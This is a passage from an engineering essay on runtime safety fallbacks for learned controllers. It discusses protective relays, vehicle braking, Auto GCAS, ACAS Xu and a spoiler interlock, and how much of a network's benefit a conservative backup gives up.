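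Only the tree goes into service, so the manufacturer should measure the tree's own false and missed trips. Disagreement between the tree and the network is not a safety problem in itself. If the tree misses 30 faults in 1,000, the network 20 and the old rule 40, distillation has kept half of the network's improvement over the old rule in missed trips.

### When neither tripping nor waiting is safe

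Proofs for Simplex and shields require a region in which at least one action is safe, and a trigger may not have one. For example, a relay's readings may fit both a starting motor and a short circuit. Tripping would cut off customers if a motor is starting, and waiting would let the line burn if there is a short circuit. Neither action counts as safe, because a safe action must be safe in every situation that fits the readings. The same is true of an air-defence battery that cannot tell a missile from a friendly aircraft.

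The objection refutes any claim that a backup makes every trigger safe. Schweiger and colleagues cite a finding that certified backup controllers will not be possible for every application of complex AI. For some triggers, engineers can only choose the less harmful error, weighing the harm of each against the probability of a real fault. The learned relay's rewards in the first section reflected the same tradeoff.

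A written rule can still serve as the fallback here, but being familiar does not make it safe. Its owner may know from years of service how often it triggers falsely, and can promise that the system will behave as it used to whenever the monitor rejects the network.

That promise is weakest for the faults people most wanted the network to detect. On the solar-fed line described earlier, a short circuit might draw too little current to trip the conventional relay. If a monitor rejected the network's output during such a fault and fell back on that relay, the line would not trip. The differential relay would be a much better backup, but an owner who can install one may not need the network.

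Engineers can sometimes create a safer fallback by making errors reversible. Many overhead power lines have breakers that close again automatically shortly after a trip. If the trip was false, customers lose power only briefly, so tripping becomes the less harmful choice in more cases. An air-defence crew may be able to abort an engagement after launch, as the Army board thought the Patriot crew should have done in 2003. But the crew must recognise the mistake in the short time before the interceptor arrives.

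### What a cautious limit costs

A backup restricts the network most when engineers know little about the conditions. In the braking example, if the limit is always set for a wet road, the backup takes control 27 metres earlier than a dry road requires. In city traffic with gaps of about 50 metres, the backup would brake most of the time, and the passengers would gain little from the network. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that simple switching checks become conservative when the safety certificates they rely on are restrictive.

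Better information can recover some of the loss. A car that measured the grip of the road could switch at 43 metres on a dry road and 70 on a wet one. Similarly, Auto GCAS on the F-16 uses a terrain map to adjust its recovery altitude to the ground below. The F-22 version uses a fixed minimum altitude chosen by the pilot, which may rule out safe flight through a valley. But the safety argument has to cover any extra information the system uses. A wrong estimate of grip could delay the switch by 27 metres, so the regulator would have to examine the grip sensor.

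The ACAS Xu safety net restores the table's answer in every listed situation where the network disagrees with it, so it also removes any improvement the network had made on the table there. The network may still save memory, but the decision diagrams save more without a network.

The spoiler interlock would keep more of the benefit. Suppose the old rule was late on 1,000 recorded landings, and the network alone would have raised the panels in time on 900 of them. If the interlock let the network do so on 650 of those 900, it would keep 72% of the benefit. The other 250 landings might mostly be on flooded runways, where the tyres can slide over the water without turning. Stopping distances are longest there, so the lost 28% could include most of the overruns that the network would have prevented.

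The manufacturer can measure how much of the network's benefit the interlock removes by replaying recorded landings with and without the interlock, separately for dry and flooded runways. This takes only a few hundred recordings for each runway condition, far fewer than a test for one false trip in a billion flight hours would need. If almost all the benefit is on flooded runways and the interlock removes it, improving the written rule for detecting touchdown would make more sense than certifying the network.
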